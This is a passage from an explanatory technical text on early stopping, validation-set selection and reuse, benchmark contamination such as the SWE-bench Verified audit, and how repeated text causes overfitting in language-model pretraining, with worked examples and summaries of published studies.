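Most of these results concern classification error, which can stay constant while the predicted probabilities get worse. This happened in the ten-example classifier when one new label in ten was wrong. The label-noise experiment on cats and dogs measured test error but not test loss or calibration, so its deep networks' probabilities could have got worse too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that early stopping is unnecessary for anyone who needs reliable probabilities.

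Memorising a label can also expose private information. Farné and colleagues note that in medical diagnosis and text generation, memorising particular examples counts as a failure because the model may reveal them. Anyone who gave the ten-example classifier an input with only the tenth private feature could learn the recorded label of example 10 from the sign of the score. Stopping early would not prevent this, since the weight on that feature has the same sign as the recorded label from the first training step.

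Fitting every training label can still leave a classifier open to attack. If the tenth private feature never occurs naturally, the fully trained classifier makes no errors on new natural inputs, but an attacker who can add that feature to an input of class +1 will get a wrong answer every time. Stopping within the first 33 steps would have helped. Something similar may apply to real networks. Nakkiran and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. As they made the networks larger, the error on test inputs altered in this way rose to a prominent peak and then fell, even when every training label was correct.

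## Choosing a stopping point with held-out data

Formulas for the best stopping time depend on quantities that nobody knows in practice, such as the strength of the true signal. People therefore compute a score on a held-out validation set after every epoch or so and keep the checkpoint with the best score.

Choosing a stopping point with held-out data adds a second selection to training. Gradient descent uses the training labels to produce a series of checkpoints, and the validation labels are then used to pick one. The second selection is much weaker than the first because it can only choose among the checkpoints the run produced, whereas gradient descent can make the model reproduce every training label.

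### The patience rule

The most common stopping rule has one setting, the patience T. After each epoch, the program compares the validation loss with the lowest value so far. If the loss is lower, the program saves the checkpoint and resets a counter to zero. Otherwise it adds one to the counter. When the counter reaches T, training ends and the program returns the saved checkpoint, which is from T epochs before the final epoch. The losses below are invented.

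| Epoch | Validation loss | Lowest so far | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 3 |

With a patience of 2, training ends after epoch 5 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 3, with a loss of 0.43. The loss began to fall again at epoch 5 but was still above its lowest value, so the counter kept rising. With a patience of 3, training continues through the temporary rise, ends after epoch 10 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 7, with a loss of 0.38.

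On a given run, increasing the patience can never select a checkpoint with a higher validation loss, because it only adds checkpoints to choose from. However, it makes training take longer, and the validation loss can rise for longer than any patience chosen in advance before falling again. The right patience also depends on the learning rate, since the same rise lasts more epochs when the steps are smaller.

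### Training time against test error

Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, compared 14 stopping rules on 12 tasks with between 214 and 7,200 examples each. The rules belong to three families:

- GL stops when the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a given percentage.
- PQ divides that percentage by a measure of how fast the training error is still falling, so it tolerates a larger rise while training is making quick progress.
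- UP stops when the validation error has risen at several checks in a row, with five epochs between checks.

In the invented series, GL with a threshold of 2% would stop at epoch 4, where the loss is 4.7% above its lowest value. With a threshold of 5% it would continue to epoch 9. UP with two rises, checked at every epoch, would also continue to epoch 9, because it compares each loss with the previous one and the loss fell between epochs 4 and 5.

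Real validation curves are much rougher than this series. One of Prechelt's curves, from a network that classified types of glass, had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Training until epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, took about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

Prechelt applied all 14 rules to the same 1,296 training runs. The table gives averages for five of them, with time and error relative to GL at 2%. The last column gives the share of runs in which the rule reached the lowest validation error of any of the 14.

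| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, two rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL, 2% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| GL, 5% | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ, threshold 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP, eight rises | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slowest rules had about 4% lower test error than the fastest rule but took about four times as long. Much of the extra time was wasted. On average, PQ with a threshold of 3 trained for about three times as long as it took to reach the checkpoint it returned. A companion chapter, Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, recommends a fast rule unless such a small improvement is worth the extra training. For a model that will actually be used, it also recommends finding a reasonable stopping time, then putting the validation examples back into the training set and retraining from scratch. The best stopping time may then be slightly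 later, because there is more data.

These networks had at most 32 units in a layer, and the results are mainly of historical interest. Prechelt observed that later minima were not much lower than the first, which seemed to be the only feature all the curves shared. Double descent over training time and grokking have since provided exceptions, in which a fast stopping rule would miss a large improvement.

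### Which score to monitor

The validation score is usually computed with the same loss function used for training, but it could instead use a different loss or the final measure of success, such as accuracy. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared these options on 26 tabular datasets with small networks, and on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200, with a 50-layer residual network. They trained each network with one of three losses: cross-entropy; PolyLoss, which adds a term to cross-entropy for the probability placed on wrong answers; and C-Loss, which limits how much any single mistake can add to the loss.

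They judged the results by three target metrics, which were accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Macro-F1 averages a score over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the predicted classes follow the true ones. Every run continued to its full length, up to 20,000 epochs on the tabular data, so the researchers could compare choosing from the whole run with choosing only from the checkpoints that a patience of 20 epochs would have allowed.

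For each choice, the gap is the percentage by which the chosen checkpoint's test score falls short of the best test score in the whole run. The table gives the 95th percentile of the gap, which only one run in 20 exceeds, for tabular data and cross-entropy training.

| Target metric | Validation score | Gap, full run | Gap, patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
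| Accuracy | cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Macro-F1 | macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| Macro-F1 | cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Matthews coefficient | the coefficient itself | 10.7% | 32.4% |
| Matthews coefficient | cross-entropy | 16.5% | 18.5% |

With the full run available, choosing by the target metric beat choosing by cross-entropy in all three cases. When the same score also decided when to stop, cross-entropy did better. A likely reason is that accuracy moves in steps, while cross-entropy changes with every small shift in the probabilities. The smallest datasets left about 135 examples for validation, so each step in accuracy was 0.74 percentage points. A model that improves by 0.02 points per epoch would gain only 0.4 points in 20 epochs, which is often too little to change the number of correct answers. The stopping rule treats a tie as no improvement, so the patience runs out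 while the model is still getting better.

No validation score was best in every case. On images, a network trained and selected with cross-entropy had a gap of 18.3% in accuracy, both after a full run and with patience. Selecting by accuracy reduced the gap to 1.8% after a full run and 3.0% with patience. But when the training loss was C-Loss and the target was macro-F1, stopping on macro-F1 gave a gap of 97.2%, compared with 3.7% for selection after a full run. C-Loss was often a good validation score even for networks trained with another loss, perhaps because it resembles the error rate but changes smoothly.

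The gaps overstate how much a better rule could improve results, since the best test score in a run of 20,000 checkpoints is partly luck. A patience of 20 is very short for a run of that length, and Apicella and colleagues did not vary it. Their results suggest it would be sensible to use a smooth loss to decide when to stop and the target metric to choose among the saved checkpoints, but they did not test this combination.

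### Separating discrimination from calibration

Choosing a checkpoint by cross-entropy can give a different result from choosing by accuracy, because cross-entropy also depends on how confident the model is. For example, suppose an early checkpoint of a two-class model is right on 88% of validation examples and always gives its answer a probability of 0.80, while a late one is right on 90% but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. The late checkpoint has higher accuracy, but the early one has lower cross-entropy (about 0.39 versus 0.47 nats) because its errors are less confident.

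| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Validation loss | Loss with corrected probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 88% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Late | 90% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The validation loss is lower at the early checkpoint. But replacing the late model's 0.99 with 0.90, its actual success rate, would make it the better model by both measures.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build a stopping rule on this distinction. The population loss of a classifier f is the sum of two parts:

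L_pop(f) = calibration error + refinement error

The refinement error is the lowest loss that any function of the model's predictions could reach, so it measures how well those predictions separate the classes. The calibration error is the rest of the loss, which comes from probabilities that do not match how often the model is right. When Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their lowest values at different epochs, and the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss minimised neither.

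Poor calibration is easy to fix after training, but poor separation of the classes is not. The proposed rule therefore corrects calibration with temperature scaling after each epoch, before recording the validation loss. It keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss and then calibrates it. Temperature scaling fits only one constant to the validation data, so it adds little risk of overfitting.

Berta and colleagues report lower test losses with this rule than with ordinary early stopping, across several architectures and kinds of data. They also prove that, in a simplified model of regularised logistic regression, the two errors are lowest at different regularisation strengths. The rule makes the most difference when overconfidence causes the rise in validation loss. When one new label in ten is wrong, the ten-example classifier has its lowest loss after 39 steps, but its corrected loss is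 0.325 after every step, so the corrected loss gives no reason to stop. A single temperature cannot correct some kinds of miscalibration, such as overconfidence in one class and underconfidence in another, so the corrected loss can overestimate the refinement error.

### Stopping without validation data

Examples held out for validation can't be used for training. This hardly matters with a million examples, but with only 200, making the validation set large enough to give a reliable loss leaves less data for training and so produces a worse model. The benefit of early stopping isn't guaranteed either. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) analysed networks that can represent the true rule and found that, when there are very many examples, even stopping at the ideal time brings only a small gain.

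Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, take their signal from the training gradients instead. The slope of the training loss for a parameter is an average over n examples. Even if the slope of the population loss were zero, this average would differ from zero by chance, typically by the standard deviation of the single-example slopes divided by √n. Let gₖ be the average slope for parameter k and vₖ the variance of the single-example slopes. The rule is to stop when

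average over k of (n gₖ² / vₖ) < 1

At that point the slopes are no larger than chance alone would produce, so they probably reflect the accidents of the sample.

In the ten-example classifier, the ratio for a private weight is exactly 1 at every step, because its slope comes from a single example. The ratio for the shared weight starts at 16 and falls to 2.1 after four steps and 0.74 after seven. The rule therefore stops training after seven steps, before the model starts to reproduce the wrong label at step 34. Judged by the loss on new examples, this is rather early. If one new label in ten is wrong, that loss is 0.36 when training stops, compared with 0.325 at its lowest.

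Mahsereci and colleagues trained a logistic regression to classify breast tumour cells from 200 examples. With 60 held out for validation, the validation loss kept falling and never indicated a stopping point. The gradient rule could use all 200 examples, and it reached a lower test loss than training on 140 ever did. On MNIST, with 10,000 validation images, the gradient rule did at least as well as the validation set in three runs with mini-batches. With full gradients it stopped too early, at a test loss of about 0.12 against 0.09.

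In *GRADSTOP*, Jamshidi, Seppäläinen and colleagues (2025) extend the idea by also using how the gradients for different parameters vary together. They treat parameter settings with lower training loss as more probable given the data. From the gradients, they estimate how much of the total probability lies in settings no more probable than the current one. This share is close to 0 at the start and reaches 1 at the minimum of the training loss, and they stop training once it exceeds 0.1. The table shows average test losses for a small network on three medical datasets.

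| Dataset | Full training | Validation set | Mahsereci and colleagues' rule | GradStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 2.18 | 1.26 | 2.18 | 1.52 |
| Diabetes | 1.99 | 0.91 | 1.99 | 0.79 |
| Hepatitis | 2.76 | 0.66 | 2.76 | 0.63 |

GradStop did much better than training to the end, but it beat stopping with a validation set on only two of the three datasets, and by less than the variation between repeated runs. The older rule had the same losses as full training, apparently because it never stopped a run early. GradStop also needs the gradient of every training example at every step, which makes it impractical for large models and datasets.

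Both methods assume that training produces a better model before it reaches the minimum of the training loss. Mahsereci and colleagues constructed problems where this is false, and their rule still stopped training early, at a model worse than the final one. The deep networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, which did best after fitting every random label, might also be stopped too early. A validation set would show that their test error was still falling.

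### Overfitting to the held-out data

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation score can make that score overstate the checkpoint's true accuracy. Suppose 100 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent mistakes. On 1,000 examples, each score has a standard deviation of 1.26 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint appears to be about 83.2% accurate. Choosing it does no harm, because all 100 are equally good, but its reported accuracy is about 3 points too high.

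Checkpoints from one run are much more alike than they would be if their mistakes were independent. If one of two checkpoints is right and the other wrong on only 3.2% of examples, instead of the 32% expected from independent mistakes, the correlation between their scores is 0.9. This reduces the exaggeration to about 1 point.

Choosing a stopping point within one run is also a mild case because the checkpoints would have been the same with any other validation set. The problem is worse when each new model depends on earlier scores. For example, if 1,000 held-out examples have random yes-or-no labels, someone could submit 101 sets of random guesses, reverse every set that scores below 50%, and take a majority vote on each example. The combined guesses would score about 60% on these examples and 50% on new ones. Keeping only the best of the 101 sets would give a score of about 54% on the held-out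 examples.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose limiting what each query reveals. In their Thresholdout algorithm, analysts never see the held-out examples. They submit a model, and the algorithm compares its average scores on the training and held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns a score with random noise added. The number of queries can then grow exponentially with the number of held-out examples, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of the number of held-out examples.

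A second algorithm relies on a counting argument. After 100 yes-or-no answers about whether a model overfits, an analyst's final model is one of at most 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, one for each sequence of answers. With 1,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the correction for multiple candidates gives a margin of 0.19. If at most five of the answers are yes, there are about 79 million possible sequences and the margin falls to 0.10. Analysts who rarely overfit therefore learn little about the held-out data and can keep using it.

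In practice, few benchmarks have needed such protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept nearly the same ranking, and each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If years of tuning had overfitted models to the old test set, the newer models should have gained less on the new images. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

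In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same problem in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one held-out set throughout a competition, while a second set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The researchers compared the two sets of scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

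Similarity between models is part of the explanation, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* argued for ImageNet. A large test set also helps. With 50,000 test images, the best of 100 independent models with a true accuracy of 80% would score only about 0.4 points too high. Competitors also usually try to build better models, whereas the majority vote over random guesses only exploits the scores.

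### Test items in the training data

Held-out examples can also end up in the training data, which inflates the score. This leaks more than repeated scoring does, because each score reveals only a few bits while a leaked example gives the model the whole answer. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks would score 68% if it had memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. A larger test set would not reduce this error if the same fraction leaked.

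Leaks can also make the chosen stopping point too late, because the loss on a leaked example keeps falling as the model memorises it. In the invented training run from the first section, the validation loss was lowest after epoch 4. If half of the validation examples had been copies of training examples, the validation loss would have been lowest after epoch 5, when the loss on new examples was already rising.

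Language models are especially exposed to test data leaking into their training data because they train on text from the public internet. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark.

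OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original correction or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. The audit shows that these models had seen at least some of the tasks in training, but not how many points this added to their scores.

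The audit also found faults in the benchmark. Software engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. Memorised information is especially useful near that score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included a memorised detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the description did not give.

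OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same procedure had found fewer and milder leaks. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

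## Repeated text in language-model pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Most early large language models were trained on their text only once, which made classical overfitting unlikely because they didn't train repeatedly on the same examples. But computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, and when a model trains on the same text more than once, developers again have to decide when to stop training to avoid overfitting.

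### A single pass over fresh text

In a single pass over the data, each update still responds to the random peculiarities of its own mini-batch. But the next batch has different peculiarities, so later updates don't keep pushing the model towards the first ones. Because every batch is new to the model, the loss on that batch before the update remains an unbiased estimate of the population loss.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used the smoothed training loss in place of a test loss, which assumes that training text is not repeated. The assumption was only roughly true of the paper's largest model. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, it trained on the web pages that made up 45% of its text an average of 1.24 times, and on Wikipedia 3.40 times.

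A single pass also ends long before the training loss reaches its minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues treat it as a kind of early stopping, with the amount of text as the stopping point. The practical problem is then how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so doubling one means halving the other. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

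L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The first term is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second is the additional loss of the best possible model with only N parameters. The third covers what the model fails to learn because it takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

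The formula explains why Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, did worse than Chinchilla, a smaller model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with a similar amount of compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

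Gopher's limited training text added about five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, did better on a wide range of tasks.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio grows with compute to the power (α − β)/(α + β), so it barely changes when α and β are almost equal, as they are here. With the values above, ten times as much compute raises the ratio by only 25%. The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train some models far beyond this ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to use. As long as no text is repeated, this wastes some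 training compute but does not cause overfitting.

### What repeated text is worth

On a second pass through the training data, the loss on a batch no longer estimates the population loss, because earlier updates depended on the same text. The gradient also pushes the model to fit the same chance features of that text again. Repetition provides more training steps without a larger sample, but D, the token count in the Chinchilla formula, does not distinguish additional steps from additional data.

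Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replace D with an effective amount of data. If the model reads U unique tokens and then repeats them R times, so that R is the number of epochs minus one, the effective amount is

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

The constant R* determines how quickly repeated text loses its value, and they estimate it at about 15. For four epochs, R is 3 and the formula gives

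D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2))] = 3.72U

Four passes over a text are worth almost as much as one pass over four times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth one pass over 10.5 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes is worth more than one pass over 16 times as much.

Muennighoff and colleagues based this on more than 400 training runs with models of up to 8.7 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model of that size that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion tokens once. Galactica, an earlier model with 120 billion parameters, trained for 4.25 epochs with a steadily falling validation loss, but its developers did not compare it with a model trained on fresh text.

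Adding a different kind of text can also help. In experiments with a 4.2-billion-parameter model, Python code could make up as much as half of the training tokens without worsening the average score on natural-language tasks. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore suggest adding code to double the size of a text collection before repeating it.

The formula can't predict a rising loss, because D′ grows with every repeat, however slowly. Muennighoff and colleagues use a similar formula for the number of parameters, so adding parameters can't raise the predicted loss either. In their experiments, however, the loss eventually rose when a model had too many parameters or trained for too many epochs. For one such run, of 44 epochs, the formula gave a final loss that was far too low. They acknowledge this and expect that suitable regularisation would prevent the rise.

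### Ample compute and very little text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining with unlimited compute but limited text. They chose this case because, by the estimates they cite, web text grows by about 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. They trained their models for many epochs on the same 200 million tokens of web text.

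With ordinary settings, the held-out loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell at first and then rose as training continued. Larger models did not solve the problem. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. This is classical overfitting, and the models had more than enough capacity for it. At about 3.6 bits per parameter, the 300-million-parameter model could store 5.4 bits for each token of the text, more than the 4.9 bits per token that remain unpredictable at the lowest loss Kim and colleagues project for a single model.

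The usual weight decay in pretraining is 0.1. When Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, the best weight decay values were much higher.

| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With weight decay about 30 times the usual value for the largest models, the loss again fell steadily as model size increased. A tuned penalty had the same effect in least squares, where it removed the peak in error near the point of exact fit. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve with three adjustable constants to the four losses and estimated that even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43. This is a long extrapolation from only four points, though repeating the runs with different random seeds changed the estimate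 by at most 0.02.

Kim and colleagues reached a still lower loss with ensembles. They trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the text, and averaged the models' outputs. They estimated that the loss of a very large ensemble would approach 3.34, and an ensemble of three models was already below 3.43.

The best settings for a member of an ensemble differed from those for a single model. Training each member for more epochs with less weight decay lowered the estimated limit to 3.27, although it made the members overfit more. Averaging cancels much of this extra error, so each member can fit the text more closely than a model used alone should. A stopping point chosen for a single model can therefore be too early for a member of an ensemble.

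Kim and colleagues estimate that an ordinary training recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit for large ensembles of large models. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but when they trained a single small model, with 300 million parameters, to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the improvement.

### A formula with a cost for repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, allow the loss to rise by adding a fourth term to the Chinchilla formula:

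L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

In the third term, a repeated token counts as much as a fresh one. The fourth term is the loss added by overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. With a single pass, R is zero and the formula reduces to the original one.

The best number of epochs is reached when another pass would no longer help more than it hurts. Lovelace and colleagues estimate P at 0.023 for the usual weight decay. With this estimate, their other constants and 250 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest after about eight epochs for a model with 280 million parameters, and after four or five for one with 700 million.

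They then trained three models with the same compute on 250 million unique tokens. They chose the first model's size and number of epochs with the Chinchilla formula, counting repeated text as fresh. They used the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues for the second model and their own for the third. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The table also gives the overfitting penalty, calculated from the published constants, for the simple formula above and for a more flexible version with four constants in the penalty term.

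| Parameters | Epochs | Cost, simple version | Cost, flexible version | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 12 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 25.31 |
| 500 million | 7 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 23.91 |
| 700 million | 5 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 22.90 |

The largest model, trained for the fewest epochs, had the lowest loss. The simple version gives all three models almost the same penalty for repetition and, once the other terms are added, predicts a slightly lower loss for the smallest model. Lovelace and colleagues chose the largest model using the flexible version, in which the penalty grows as R to the power 1.68, so each additional repeat adds more to the predicted loss than the one before. The flexible version predicts losses of 3.19, 3.15 and 3.14 for the three models, with the largest last, and the measured losses were 3.23, 3.17 and 3.13.

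The simple version still summarises the data well. It explains 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. But the simple version is too coarse to use for choosing between these three models.

More compute can make a model worse if it is split badly between parameters and epochs. For 500 million unique tokens, the Chinchilla formula gave 390 million parameters and eight epochs at the lower compute budget, which resulted in a perplexity of 18.95. With twice the compute, it gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, and the perplexity rose to 20.44. The flexible version of the formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs at the higher budget, with a perplexity of 17.73.

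The same formula can measure how much regularisation helps. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P from 0.023 to 0.0071, about 70%. But in a single pass, the stronger weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget. It helped only when training repeated the text enough for the reduction in overfitting to outweigh this disadvantage. At the largest compute budget tested with 250 million unique tokens, the best choice under the usual weight decay was a 3-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs, which reached a perplexity of 23.13. Under the stronger weight decay, it was a 1-billion-parameter model trained for six epochs, which reached 20.34.

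### Larger models or more epochs

Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing the number of epochs faster than the number of parameters when compute grows but text does not. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend larger models and fewer epochs beyond a certain compute budget.

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla formula. Muennighoff and colleagues took these from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, who had prepared their text differently. The borrowed constants explain only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, while constants fitted to those runs explain 99%. With the new constants, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

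This is a convincing criticism of the formula, but Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly. They compared two models trained with the same compute on 25 billion unique tokens. One was the size given by the Chinchilla formula, and the other had 27% fewer parameters and trained for more epochs. The smaller model had the lower loss.

Both results may be right, because the experiments covered different conditions. The models in the direct test had at most about a third of a parameter per unique token. With the value of P that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' data, 0.0029, each repeat would add at most about 0.001 nats to the loss, too little to affect the choice. The best model in the test on 250 million tokens had 2.8 parameters per unique token, and at that ratio each repeat adds about 0.065 nats in the simple version. The advice to stop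 repeating and enlarge the model is therefore best supported when there is very little text for the size of the model. Because the two values of P differ eightfold, it would also be unwise to apply one training recipe's limit on epochs to another.

### Repeats inside a larger collection

Text collections are often mostly fresh text, with some documents that appear many times. Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2022 that repeating 0.1% of the training text 100 times made a model significantly worse. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured this harm in terms of compute. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters and always took 90% of the tokens from fresh documents. The other 10% came from a smaller pool, which they repeated a few times in some runs and thousands of times in others.

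The damage was greatest between the extremes of a large pool repeated a few times and a tiny pool repeated many times. The largest model, trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, did worst when a pool of about 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times. The smallest model did worst when it read about 50,000 tokens around 1,400 times. A large pool with few repeats is close to fresh text, while a tiny pool is easy to memorise, after which its gradient is probably too small to do much more damage. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples, so the peak is not specific to language models.

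At its worst point in each series, the held-out loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. These increases matter because lowering the loss takes a great deal of compute. The worst run of the 344-million-parameter model was only as good as a run without repetition that used 67% of the compute. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, it would have matched a run that used about 90%, so they must also have interfered with what the model learned from the fresh text. The 67% figure depends on a curve fitted to only six runs and is less certain than the existence of a peak in the loss.

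The results do not extend simply to much larger models, because the most harmful number of repeats in the fitted trend falls almost in proportion to model size and drops below one, where it is meaningless, at about 60 billion parameters. According to the abstract, the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute, but the fitted exponent of 0.93 means it grows slightly slower.

### Smaller batches and new sequences

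Smaller batches can also delay overfitting. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens, and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. All three models did best with batches of about 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, while developers of similar models commonly use 512 sequences or more. For the largest model, the smaller batch lowered the validation loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and moved the best stopping point from epoch 8 to epoch 20.

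The training loss would have been a poor guide for choosing the batch size. Late in training, the model with batches of 512 had a lower training loss than the one with batches of 64 but a higher validation loss. Min suggests that the noise in small-batch gradients acts as regularisation. Batches of 16 were too small, because the additional steps made the model fit the training text more closely without improving its predictions on new text.

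The order and grouping of the text also matter. Pretraining programs usually join documents and cut the result into sequences of equal length. Min compared keeping these sequences and batches the same in every epoch with shuffling the sequences and with repacking the documents into new sequences. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's lowest validation loss for each method.

| How the text is presented in each epoch | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 |
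|---|---|---|
| Same sequences and batches | 3.011 | 3.205 |
| Same sequences, shuffled | 2.977 | 3.124 |
| Documents repacked into new sequences | 2.971 | 3.064 |

Repacking helped more with the large batch, which had less noise of its own. Min lowered the loss a little further, to 2.946 with batches of 64, by using the same weights for input and output tokens and applying weight decay to them. The best stopping point moved to epoch 32.

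These results also qualify the advice to multiply weight decay by 30. With batches of 64, the best weight decay for the largest model stayed at 0.3 from the first epoch to the best stopping point. Kim and colleagues needed 3.2 for a model of similar size, but they used a fifth as much text. The right amount of weight decay depends on how much regularisation the rest of the training recipe provides.

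Training with small batches takes longer because it needs more steps, which must run one after another. One epoch of a billion tokens takes about 3,800 steps with batches of 64 and about 480 with batches of 512. Min's extrapolation suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model could take over 20 years to reach its near-optimal stopping point on 10 trillion unique tokens. Larger batches can be better when time is very short, but a smaller batch on fewer processors sometimes reached a lower loss than a larger batch on more processors in the same time.

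### Changing the text itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, altered the text during training so that the model did not see identical inputs in every epoch. They used a 150-million-parameter model and 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of what the Chinchilla rule suggests. Without these alterations, the validation loss reached its minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose.

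| Change during training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with a blank marker | 3.910 | 28 |
| Read half of the sequences backwards | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move a middle passage to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Sometimes predict a token further ahead | 3.870 | 60 |

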